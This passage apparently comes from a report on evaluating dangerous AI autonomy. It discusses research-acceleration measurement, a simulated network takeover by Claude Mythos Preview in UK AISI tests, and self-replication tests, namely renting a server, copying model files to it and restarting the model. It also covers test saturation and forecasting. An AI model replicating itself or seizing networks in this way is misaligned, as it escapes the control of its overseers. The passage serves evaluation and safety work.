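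Comparing companies is harder still, because OpenAI's success rates and Claude's share of Anthropic's research measure different things. A regulator who wanted to know which company was closer to automating its research would have to require both to collect the same data, or else test both companies' models on the same benchmarks.

### Dangers that evaluators can't wait to observe

Research acceleration is unusual among autonomy risks because it can build up gradually, so METR can measure it while it happens. Measuring rogue replication that way would be dangerous, so evaluators have to test whether a model is capable of it before any real attempt, usually with a harmless version of the whole project or some of its parts.

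UK AISI's simulated network attacks are tests of this kind for hacking. When Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated company network, that was evidence of a dangerous ability, whether the attack would have taken a person 20 hours or 200. For replication, an evaluator could check whether an agent can rent and pay for a server, copy a model's files to it and restart the model there. Each result would be easier to relate to the danger than a time horizon based mostly on ordinary software work.

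An agent that passes a test of each part of replication separately might still be unable to replicate in the real world, because the parts have to work together and police or cloud companies may intervene. Failing a test is also weak evidence of safety, because a test usually covers one route and an agent may find another. Making the test more realistic can create the danger it is meant to measure, as happened in UK AISI's July incident.

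These tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low". A commentary with the same title, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before and noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Once a model passes all the tests, they can no longer support a claim that it is safe, and they don't measure how far its abilities exceed them.

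If an agent fails a test of copying itself to a server, the result alone doesn't show whether the next model will succeed or whether that is three years away. Partial scores help when the agent completes some of the steps. Otherwise, an evaluator has to estimate how far off success is from a broader trend, such as time horizons or the ECI. The ECI can show how quickly models are improving overall, but time horizons are measured in hours, and a person who knows how to set up a server can at least estimate how many hours the missing work would take.
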